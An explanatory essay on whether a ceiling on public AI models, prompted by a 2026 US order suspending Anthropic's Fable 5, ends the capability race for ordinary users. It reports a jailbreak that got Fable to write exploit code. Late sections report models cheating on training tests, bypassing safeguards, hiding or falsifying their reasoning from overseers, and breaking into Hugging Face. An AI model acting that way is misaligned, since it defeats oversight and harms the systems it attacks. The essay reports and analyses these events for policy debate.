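# Whether a ceiling on public AI models ends the race for ordinary users

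## Public and internal models, and the June 2026 order against Fable 5

A public ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or practice that keeps models above some level of capability from the public while their developers keep building stronger ones. The United States came close to having one in June 2026, when the government forced the AI company Anthropic to take its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline three days after launch. One blogger concluded that the AI arms race was over for the average person. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so the ban itself did little to settle that question. The effect of a lasting ceiling on ordinary users would depend on how much more capable companies' internal models can become than their public ones, and on how that gap changes as new models replace old ones.

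A public model is one that anyone can use, free or for a fee. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. The frontier is the highest capability reached at a given time. The public frontier tends to lie below the internal one because developers usually keep new models internal for a while before releasing them. The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, measured in months or in capability. A generation is a new flagship model that clearly surpasses its developer's previous one.

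### From training to release

Training a large language model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model handles text well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic pretrained Fable 5 on web text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant with particular habits and limits. Anthropic saved snapshots of the model during training and tested several, including a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. Outside evaluators also tested some versions. A company officer then judged how the new model changed Anthropic's existing risk analysis before the launch.

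Staff were using the model well before that last step. Anthropic reports "extensive internal use during the pre-release period", for tasks ranging from translating safety tests to adding features to its coding tool. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists other recent models that their makers also appear to have used internally first: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some gap between internal use and public release is therefore ordinary. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4.

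*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as the use of a system for real work only within the organization that built it. Such a system often refuses less than its public counterpart. It may also have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs, and staff can keep retraining it without settling on a fixed version. So the same weights can do more for an employee than for a customer. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can also make a difference, though earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with elaborate harnesses, while Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal one. Internal use produces no customer complaints, reviews or press coverage, so outsiders mostly learn the size of the gap between internal and public systems from what the company chooses to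 disclose.

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run a copy with enough computing power, so its developer cannot withdraw access. Anthropic keeps Fable's weights on servers and sends customers only the model's replies, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs call the model). This is why the company could switch Fable off worldwide in one evening. A rival can still copy some of a strong model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts at this.

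### Why a developer may hold a model back

Anthropic had already chosen to withhold one model from the public that spring. Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so in April the company gave it only to selected firms, through Project Glasswing, to let them repair their systems first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts twelve launch partners and then about forty more companies. Releasing a model only to approved organizations is called trusted access.

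Anthropic released Fable 5 to end that restriction. It has the same weights as a restricted model, Mythos 5, but more safeguards. Anthropic's launch post describes classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The system card also lists work on frontier AI development. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead (known as fallback). By Anthropic's early count, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The public thus got most of the use of a class of model that only a handful of organizations could access less than three months earlier, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

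Labs have motives besides danger for holding models back. One is limited capacity. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable than it could easily serve, and at launch it already planned to drop the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge for use separately. Labs may also fear distillation, or want to keep the advantage of a strong research tool to themselves. That advantage could become very large if AI models come to build more capable AI models in a repeating cycle, which is called recursive self-improvement. Of the participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), twenty gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that labs would never sell their largest models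 and would instead distill them into cheaper ones for customers. Twenty people's forecasts are weak evidence of what labs will do, but the motives they named would exist without any government order.

### The events of 2 June to 1 July

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show such models to the government for up to 30 days before passing them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days come before this sharing with partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. Trump also specified that nothing in the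 section authorized mandatory licensing. The deadline fell at the start of August, so the framework was unfinished when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance. Officials were also uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, report that Glasswing's members had come to include a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. They also report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came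 out.

A discovery by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another matter, and officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

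Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official recalls hours of talks, starting early Friday, in which the administration tried to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source remembers a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Nobody disputes how the day ended. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

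David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to relent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation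 of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He did not describe that evaluation, and the public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change that list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable, and on the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, with an added classifier against Amazon's technique. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the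 frontier in areas relevant to national security.

### The legal form of the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, tells one company that it now needs a license for some export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a regulation goes through. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the usual case, in which the bureau tells a chip exporter that it needs a license to sell to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, named two products and covered foreigners everywhere.

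Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes its central demand for a license before any transfer of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever supported a license requirement for every foreign person regardless of country, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The demand also applied inside the United States, because export law treats the release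 of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. It therefore covered Anthropic's staff on work visas, but not lawful permanent residents, who do not count as foreign persons.

The weak point was the idea that using a model amounts to exporting it. A Fable user never receives the weights. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The government could answer that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities from its replies. Harvard Law Review counters this with a close parallel. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though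 a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government. Writing before the letter was public, he thought a model's answers about cyberattacks might count as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Lutnick did not use this argument in the published letter, which restricted the models and not particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and a week later the Department withdrew the controls.

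The order's omissions matter more to the question of a ceiling than its legal theory. Lutnick set no level of capability above which other models would need a license, and no rule for the next model from Anthropic or any other company. He gave no reasons, and the requirement was to last "until further notice". The nearest thing to a general rule came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, to make sure that the country's security agencies had hardened their defenses enough. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary framework. Both officials were describing a check that models could pass, rather than a permanent ceiling.

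### A ceiling, a cap on training, a delay and a condition

Several kinds of limit can remove a model from public use on a given day, but their effects over successive generations of models differ greatly. Let I(t) be the capability of the internal frontier at time t, and P(t) the capability of the public frontier.

Under a public ceiling at level L, the capability of public models, P(t), is the smaller of L and the capability of the labs' internal models, I(t). Once the labs pass L, public models stay at L and the gap, I(t) − L, widens with every generation. A cap on training holds I(t) at or below L, so internal models stop at the same level as public ones. A delay of d months makes P(t) equal to I(t − d), so public models keep improving but stay d months behind. The gap in capability can still widen if progress speeds up. A waiting period restricts the developer rather than its customers,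 by barring it from using a new model to improve its successors for some time after training.

A condition on safeguards lets a developer release a model of any strength, provided that it blocks certain uses. Under Fable 5's safeguards, for example, the public has the frontier model in most areas and roughly Opus 4.8 in hacking or biology. The level in those two areas is not fixed, because Anthropic routes blocked requests to its most recent Opus model, which improves over time.

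Lutnick's order does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It did not restrict training, although for two weeks it kept Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models. For the public, it was in effect a suspension of less than three weeks, which ended in something like a condition on safeguards plus early access for the government. The condition could have been impossible to meet. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts in which officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, and security specialists know of no way to build those. Such a condition would in effect be a ceiling, and Anthropic complained on 12 June that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

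Whether the threshold for controlling a model rises over time depends on the test a government uses. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two. Under the first, a government controls a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, so the threshold rises as rivals catch up, and models that were once forbidden become permitted. Under the second, it controls any model with a dangerous ability, so the threshold stays fixed and nearly every new model eventually exceeds it. Hoefer expects some pull toward the second test because it is easier to administer. An agency can test one model for one ability without tracking what every other model can do.

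## The case that a public ceiling ends the race for ordinary users

Ross Palmer's short post *Did we just hit the first AI "speed limit"?*, written while Fable 5 was offline, compared limits on AI to speed limits on cars. In 1896 Walter Arnold got the world's first speeding ticket, for driving at 8 miles an hour. Cars have improved enormously since then, up to today's Formula 1 racers, but in most places people still can't legally drive faster than 65. Palmer asked whether the order against Fable had set the first such limit for AI. Ordinary people would then be unable to use any later model at any price, while "Formula 1 models will continue to get better behind closed doors". If so, he wrote, "for the average Joe the arms race of AI is already over", because no future model would be less powerful than the ones the government had just banned. He ended by acknowledging that the limit might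 be only the 8 mph of its day, and that the worry might look silly in a few years.

Palmer claimed less than the slogan suggests, because he only asked a question and drew a conclusion from one possible answer. His comparison fits a public ceiling well in that a speed limit applies on public roads but not on racetracks. It fits less well on access, since buying a Ferrari doesn't require a license from the Commerce Department, whereas Fable's users lost access to the model itself. The legal limit in his example also rose over time, from under 8 mph to 65 mph.

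### The argument in steps

Palmer made the argument in a few sentences and left several assumptions unstated. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. The government sets a ceiling at the level of the banned model, keeps every model that strong or stronger from the public, and never raises the ceiling.
2. Every later flagship is at least as capable as the banned model.
3. The government applies the rule to all developers, and none of them gets around it.
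4. Therefore no later flagship reaches the public.
5. Therefore it makes no difference to what an ordinary person can use which lab has the best model.

Step 4 follows because the rule permits only models below F, the capability of the banned model, and every later flagship is at F or above. Step 5 follows because overtaking a rival with a model nobody can buy does not change the products on sale. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is weaker than it seems.

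The first premise was doubtful even in June, because Lutnick's order gave no level. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to ask him what the rule was. The twelve questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included what would persuade the Commerce Department to restore access, whether other public models had the same ability, whether the Department had evaluated all models against one standard, and whether it intended to send similar letters to other developers. If there had been a fixed ceiling, Lutnick could have answered most of these questions by stating it.

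The idea that flagships only get stronger had better support. The Remote Labor Index measures how many realistic freelance-style projects a model can complete to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the best model completed 2.5% of them in October 2025, and that Fable 5 completed 16.1%, about twice as many as Opus 4.8. A developer also has little reason to launch a flagship that does worse than its last one.

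Palmer's readers soon had some evidence about consistency. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). That made it harder to see the Fable order as a grudge against one company. But it is hard to call the restriction a rule, because OpenAI was complying with a request, and when the restrictions ended in July a White House official told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the company had never needed permission. Anthropic had made almost the same inference as Palmer in its 12 June complaint about a halt to new releases, but it offered the prospect as a reason to drop the government's standard, while Palmer wondered whether the halt would simply happen.

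He wrote that no future AI models would be weaker than the banned ones, which is true of flagships but not of new models in general. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI said that only Sol, the flagship, went beyond its earlier models. A ceiling based only on capability could have let the other two through, although OpenAI held back all three in June. There was also a lot of room under the ceiling. A model that completed 12% of the Remote Labor Index projects would have comfortably beaten Opus 4.8 and still fallen short of Fable.

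### Three generations under a fixed ceiling

For example, suppose that two labs, A and B, each build three flagships, and that a single score captures capability (the numbers here are invented). Lab A's first flagship scores 100, and the government bans it and any other model that scores 100 or more. The best older model on the market scores 80.

| Generation | Lab A's flagship | Lab B's flagship | Best public model with the ceiling | Best public model without it |
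|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 170 | 90 | 170 |
| 3 | 260 | 240 | 90 | 260 |

Lab B benefits from the first generation because it has the second-best model overall and the best one that anyone can buy. After that, the lead passes to B and then back to A, but customers notice no change. The gap between the best internal model and the best public one grows from 10 points to 80 and then to 170.

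The labs can also build smaller models designed to stay under the limit. Those could raise the public's best from 90 to 99 at most, while the internal frontier gains 160 points. Public progress continues for a while and then stops, so Palmer's overstatement about future models only slightly weakens his conclusion about the best ability available.

His doubt about 8 mph is a much stronger objection. Suppose the government raises the ceiling to 200 in the third generation. Lab B can then release its older model, and the public jumps from 90 to 170 at once. A one-generation delay would put the public at 170 at the same moment. Palmer was writing in what amounted to the first generation, when a fixed ceiling, a rising ceiling and a delay all looked the same to customers because each made the new model unavailable. In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht had forecast the delay. He expected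 security agencies and trusted firms to get each new model first, and everyone else to get unrestricted use only once the next generation was already going through the same process.

The single score also hides differences between abilities. Officials objected to Fable because of its skill at hacking, and a later flagship could be better than Fable at everything else while offering the public less hacking skill. In that case the second premise fails for the ability the government cares about, and the model can go on sale. Alberto Romero disputed whether that would give ordinary users the frontier again.

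### A ceiling inside a released model

Romero writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, he told his readers in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, "You are all behind the frontier now." He thought they would probably keep access to models up to "Opus 4.X and GPT-5.X" but was unsure about anything beyond. Five days later Fable was back. He then made a different argument in *Fable is Back*, one that doesn't depend on a ban.

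Romero based the case mostly on Anthropic's statement about the return. The company conceded that it is probably impossible to make a model proof against every jailbreak. The government can take a model off the market when somebody finds one, so a developer will block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Anthropic said it had left a much larger safety margin for Fable than in any earlier launch. The classifier it added after Amazon's discovery would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 would answer those instead. Romero pointed out that people use frontier models mainly for coding. Later and better models would presumably have to fall back to the same level. He therefore wondered whether the effective frontier for the public now stopped at Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and doubted that anyone would see a "non-capped" model again.

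Romero also noticed a clause in Lutnick's letter that lets the Commerce Department reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change". In AI, circumstances change with every generation of models, and Romero expected each gain in capability to bring more safeguards.

How much capability a user loses depends on how often the fallback happens. In the example, Lab B's second model scores 170 and the old model scores 80. If a share *b* of someone's requests goes to the old model, the average capability behind their answers is 170 − 90*b*. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the fallback in Anthropic's early count, and at 5% of requests the average is still 165.5. It drops to 80 only when every request goes to the old model, which may be close to true for a security researcher but is far from true for someone drafting contracts. The early count predates the new classifier, and an average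 can understate the harm, since one blocked step may spoil a long job. Even so, Romero exaggerates when he claims that "very clearly safe" amounts to being unable to do anything much. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor who had described Fable's guardrails as a "glass ceiling" in June, could trigger them by asking about a plant cell. But he also called Fable the most powerful AI yet for everything the guardrails allowed, and said that the payments company Stripe had used it to migrate a 50-million-line codebase in a day.

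Romero's guess that the fallback will stay where it is could hold for hacking and parts of biology, even though the Opus models that answer blocked requests keep improving. A future Opus that could hack as well as Fable would need the same safeguards as Fable, so the fallback can get better at blocked subjects only until it becomes dangerous itself. In those subjects, something like Palmer's fixed ceiling could last through many generations, while the same models keep improving at everything else. This narrower conclusion is easier to defend than Romero's.

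### Whether most people need the strongest model

The race could also end for ordinary users without government action, if they already have as much capability as they can use. David Bachman, a mathematics professor, argued this in *How much intelligence do you really need?* in the same weeks as Palmer. He also used cars as a comparison, but his speed limit depends on what people need to do, whereas Palmer's is set by the state. A golf cart costs about $15,000, a Toyota Camry $30,000 and a Ferrari $350,000. Extra speed is worth paying for until every car can reach the speed limit, but after that the Ferrari doesn't get you to the grocery store any sooner. Bachman used to tell people to pay for the best AI they could afford. He changed his mind after GPT-5.4 did nearly everything he asked of it and the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic seemed only slightly better. He suggested that Fable,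 which went offline before he could try it, might be "the first Formula 1 car of AI".

In *When will language models be good enough?*, AI researcher Colin Raffel (2026) compared language models to airplanes. In the 1960s Boeing thought of the 747 as a sideline to its supersonic project, but sixty years later airliners still look like the 747, because halving flight times was never worth the cost and the noise. Raffel doubted that anyone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle Erdős's conjectures.

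Some measurements support these impressions. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran about a million queries through more than 20 models small enough for a personal computer. Half the queries were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the others were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, a small model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of a much larger model. For the other queries, it had to match a reference answer. At least one small model succeeded on 88.7% of the queries. The best single model averaged 71.4%, up from 23.2% for the best in 2023.

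These were mostly single questions with single answers, and people tend to ask a chatbot for what they think it can do. Neither is true of long jobs that a user would like to hand over completely. On the Remote Labor Index, even Fable failed about five projects in six. Analyst Max Weinbach told Fast Company, in *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*, that smaller models break down on this sort of work and that almost anyone would pay $20 a month to get the right answer the first time.

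Figures on which models people choose are also suggestive, but they need careful reading. Simon Willison (2025) cites figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on use of the company's slower and stronger "reasoning" models. While customers had to select one from a menu, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus users used one on a given day. Those shares then rose to 7% and 24%. The low starting point fits Bachman's view, but the large, rapid rise suggests that the menu had put off many people who could use the better model. Ordinary users also differ widely from one another. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that heavy Plus users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the median Plus user.

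Bachman's view makes Palmer's conclusion more plausible and less alarming. Somebody who never needs more than 90 points loses nothing when the labs reach 260. But needs can grow, and Azeem Azhar, who told Fast Company that nobody needs a Nobel-level intelligence to appeal a parking ticket, also expected cheap AI to create habits that only frontier models could satisfy later. A person who has enough today could later decide to buy a more capable model, but a ceiling would prevent that.

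### What ordinary users could still gain or lose

"The race" can refer to at least four things that matter to a user, and Palmer's argument applies to them very unevenly.

It applies in full to the best ability on offer. If the premises hold, that ability climbs to the ceiling and stays there.

Labs could still sell the same ability for less under a ceiling. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it would fall to an eighth in two years. Leicht agrees that any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheap, but adds that the frontier has grown more expensive. Customers under a ceiling would buy only at fixed levels, where prices fall.

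The argument is half right about the choice of supplier. Users would no longer have a reason to switch to a lab because of its position at the internal frontier. But a fixed ceiling is easier to catch up with than a moving frontier, so more companies might offer models just below it, and people could choose between them on price, privacy or reliability. Business customers have already moved in this direction. The Next Web (2026) describes companies picking the cheapest model that meets their quality bar for each task. Step 5 is therefore true only of ability, since customers could still care a good deal about which lab was cheapest.

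Finally, the argument has no premise about how AI affects a person's life. For many people the direct effects are still small. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Benedict Evans wrote in February 2026 that if 80% of ChatGPT's users open it a couple of times a week at most, it hasn't changed their lives. But a model can affect people who never use it, through an employer, a competitor or a criminal who does. Leicht was concerned about this kind of competition. He called the years when rich and poor had the same AI the "Andy Warhol era", and thought it was ending. In his view, a good-enough model is no longer enough once a rival has the best one. A freelance programmer limited to a 90-point model might be content until an approved company with access to a 260-point model bids for the same contract.

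## The case that the race goes on

Some people argue that the race goes on for ordinary users because it still affects them, even if they can't buy the strongest models. A freelance programmer, for example, can lose a contract to a company with a stronger model that nobody will sell her. Others doubt that a ceiling would hold for long, and some lab employees expect the race to continue but want a ceiling anyway.

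### A ceiling as a delay

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, published *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* in the Guardian on 16 June, four days after the order. He thought the order wouldn't help because the problem was the general growth of AI capabilities, which had been going on for years, and Fable was just one more step. He told readers to assume that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Fable and open-source models less than a year, so "any ban only serves to delay the problem for a short while".

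Schneier was writing about danger, but the timetable works the same way for ordinary users. If criminals can get a Fable-level model from somebody else within a year, so can everyone else. Suppose that a ceiling at level L binds only some developers, and that the best model from the others matches the internal frontier d months late. The public then has whichever is better, the ceiling or the late model:

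P(t) = max(L, I(t − d))

The ceiling limits what people can use for about the first d months. After that, developers who aren't bound by the ceiling exceed it, so it only delays people's access to more capable models.

A delay can still leave users far behind the best models. In the invented example with two labs, the best internal model went from 100 points to 170 to 260, while the best public model stayed at 90. If a rival not bound by the ceiling is two generations behind, the public gets a 100-point model in the third generation, which is hardly better than 90, and gets the 260-point model two generations later. Schneier's "short while" is therefore short only if models improve slowly or the rival is close behind.

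Schneier's argument contradicts Palmer's assumption that the rule applies to every developer and that none gets around it. He thought no institution could ensure that. There is no world government to constrain the companies, and he saw no willingness in the United States to regulate them evenly. A delay might be useful if countries used it to agree on what to do, but he saw no mechanism for that either.

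He also pointed to harnesses, the software around a model. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, people argued over whether its power came from the model or the harness, and open-source programmers set out to build harnesses that could get similar results from other models. By Schneier's account, they largely succeeded. A company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few Mythos hacking abilities that outsiders could verify, and another group matched Fable's performance with several cheaper models working together. Improving a harness doesn't require a data center, and a rule about models doesn't cover harnesses.

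This helps experts more than it helps Palmer's average Joe. Schneier himself thought Fable stood out less for its raw problem-solving than for working without a sophisticated harness. A user could give it a hard goal in a few words and it would find a way to achieve it. Experienced developers had been getting similar behavior from AI since the year before, and Fable made it available to everyone. So a ban takes little away from those developers but removes what was new for everyone else, at least until somebody packages a good harness as a finished product. That could happen quickly, since software is easy to copy, but Schneier didn't show that it had.

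He wanted governments to fund open-source harnesses and open models as a public alternative to the companies' products. In July he went further in an article for Foreign Policy. The summary in Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026) reads: "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense."

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, also opposed the order, but he was more hopeful about the models than Schneier, who regarded the ban as useless against a real danger. Krikorian thought it took away a means of protection. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he argued that locking down the most powerful models protects nobody and only shows who is in control. He was also troubled that no rules described how the government could switch such a model off.

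### Internal use comes before release

A different argument against Palmer would hold even if no rival ever caught up. A lab uses its best model internally before anyone else can buy it, and that use shapes what the lab sells later. Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, published an early version of this argument in April 2025 in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to be the first to use their own most advanced systems, and thought a growing number of those systems might stay inside the lab, "possibly for the entirety of their service period".

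A lab might keep its best model to itself for two reasons. First, AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a lab that could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from using its model than from selling access to it. Second, if the first company to reach human-level AI takes the whole market, each company has a motive to keep its best model away from competitors until it has one that can win.

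The second reason is a problem for Schneier's timetable because rivals learn from public models, through distillation or just by seeing what is possible. If the leading labs stop releasing their best models, the lag of d months could grow.

The evidence in 2025 was thin, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI had kept Voice Engine, a speech generator, inside the company for more than a year. An Anthropic employee had said that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. But the public did eventually get chatbots and speech generators, so these are examples of delay. A better example of lasting secrecy is Safe Superintelligence, a startup whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. It will probably keep any weaker systems it builds first inside the company.

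In January 2026 Kwon and Casper described internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because labs use their strongest models to speed up the research behind the next ones. Choices that labs make out of outsiders' view therefore determine which public models exist later, and when. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

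How far this contradicts Palmer depends on the kind of limit. Under a delay or a rising ceiling, faster research inside the labs eventually means better models for everyone. Under a ceiling fixed at L, faster research can't lift public models above L, although it could make the models below L cheaper. Internal models would then affect the public mainly in other ways. Kwon and Casper mention Elon Musk's plan to have his company's model, Grok, process every post and video on X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. That would affect X users even if they never open Grok.

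Their main concern was oversight. They compared the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, and found three gaps.

- **Scope.** The Senate bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment can never apply to a model that stays inside. California and New York do cover internal use. They require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
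- **Timing.** The laws mostly assume a product with distinct versions, whereas a company can change an internal model every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a model passes an assessment in January, goes through small changes throughout February, and by March can do substantially more. Under the California and New York laws, the company need not report the changes between its quarterly summaries if it judges each one too small to count, and the summaries don't have to include the underlying test data.
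- **Information.** Officials, like other outsiders, depend on the developer to learn what an internal model can do. The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials first have to know whom to ask. New York makes developers register, without making them list their internal models.

A public ceiling would leave the strongest models inside companies, where these laws are weakest. Under the EU's code, for example, a company writes a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market. If the company keeps the model internal, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. A government that bars release could therefore know less about the strongest models.

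That conclusion comes from reading legal texts. Kwon and Casper don't document any company using these gaps to avoid scrutiny, and a government can obtain information in other ways, as Anthropic's promise of early access in June shows. The gaps would also be hard to close. A law could apply to any model that does important work for its developer, but regulators would have to rely on the developer's description of that work. It could instead apply to any model that takes more than a set amount of computing to run. Officials could check that more easily, but computing use might be a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

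### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people at the labs accept that internal models will keep improving and still don't want the public to have them. Madison Mills reported their views for Axios on 24 November in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones. By then, unreleased models had proved the Riemann hypothesis and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models.

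The employees were worried about control. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests, and may bypass safeguards if that earns a higher score. Labs have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

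Insiders drew different conclusions from this. Some thought the problem was fixable, so the models could presumably go on sale after a fix. Others wanted the companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders narrower products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. A third group thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Mills doesn't say how many people held each view, and her sources are anonymous, so her report is good evidence that the staff are divided but not of where most of them stand.

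A few insiders had already spoken under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

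The proposed narrower products would do only a few approved jobs, roughly the reverse of Fable's safeguards, which allow almost anything except a few blocked subjects. Palmer's single ceiling would then no longer describe what people can buy. Someone might pay to have an unreleased model check a proof or a contract, and that service could improve with every generation while the best general-purpose assistant stayed the same. Labs would still compete for customers, but each lab would decide which jobs its best model could do for them.

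Keeping a model away from customers helps prevent them from using it to attack hospitals. It does much less to prevent the model from deceiving the people in charge of it, because a lab's own staff use it first, often with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's spokesperson made this objection in reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", the spokesperson added, and had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work.

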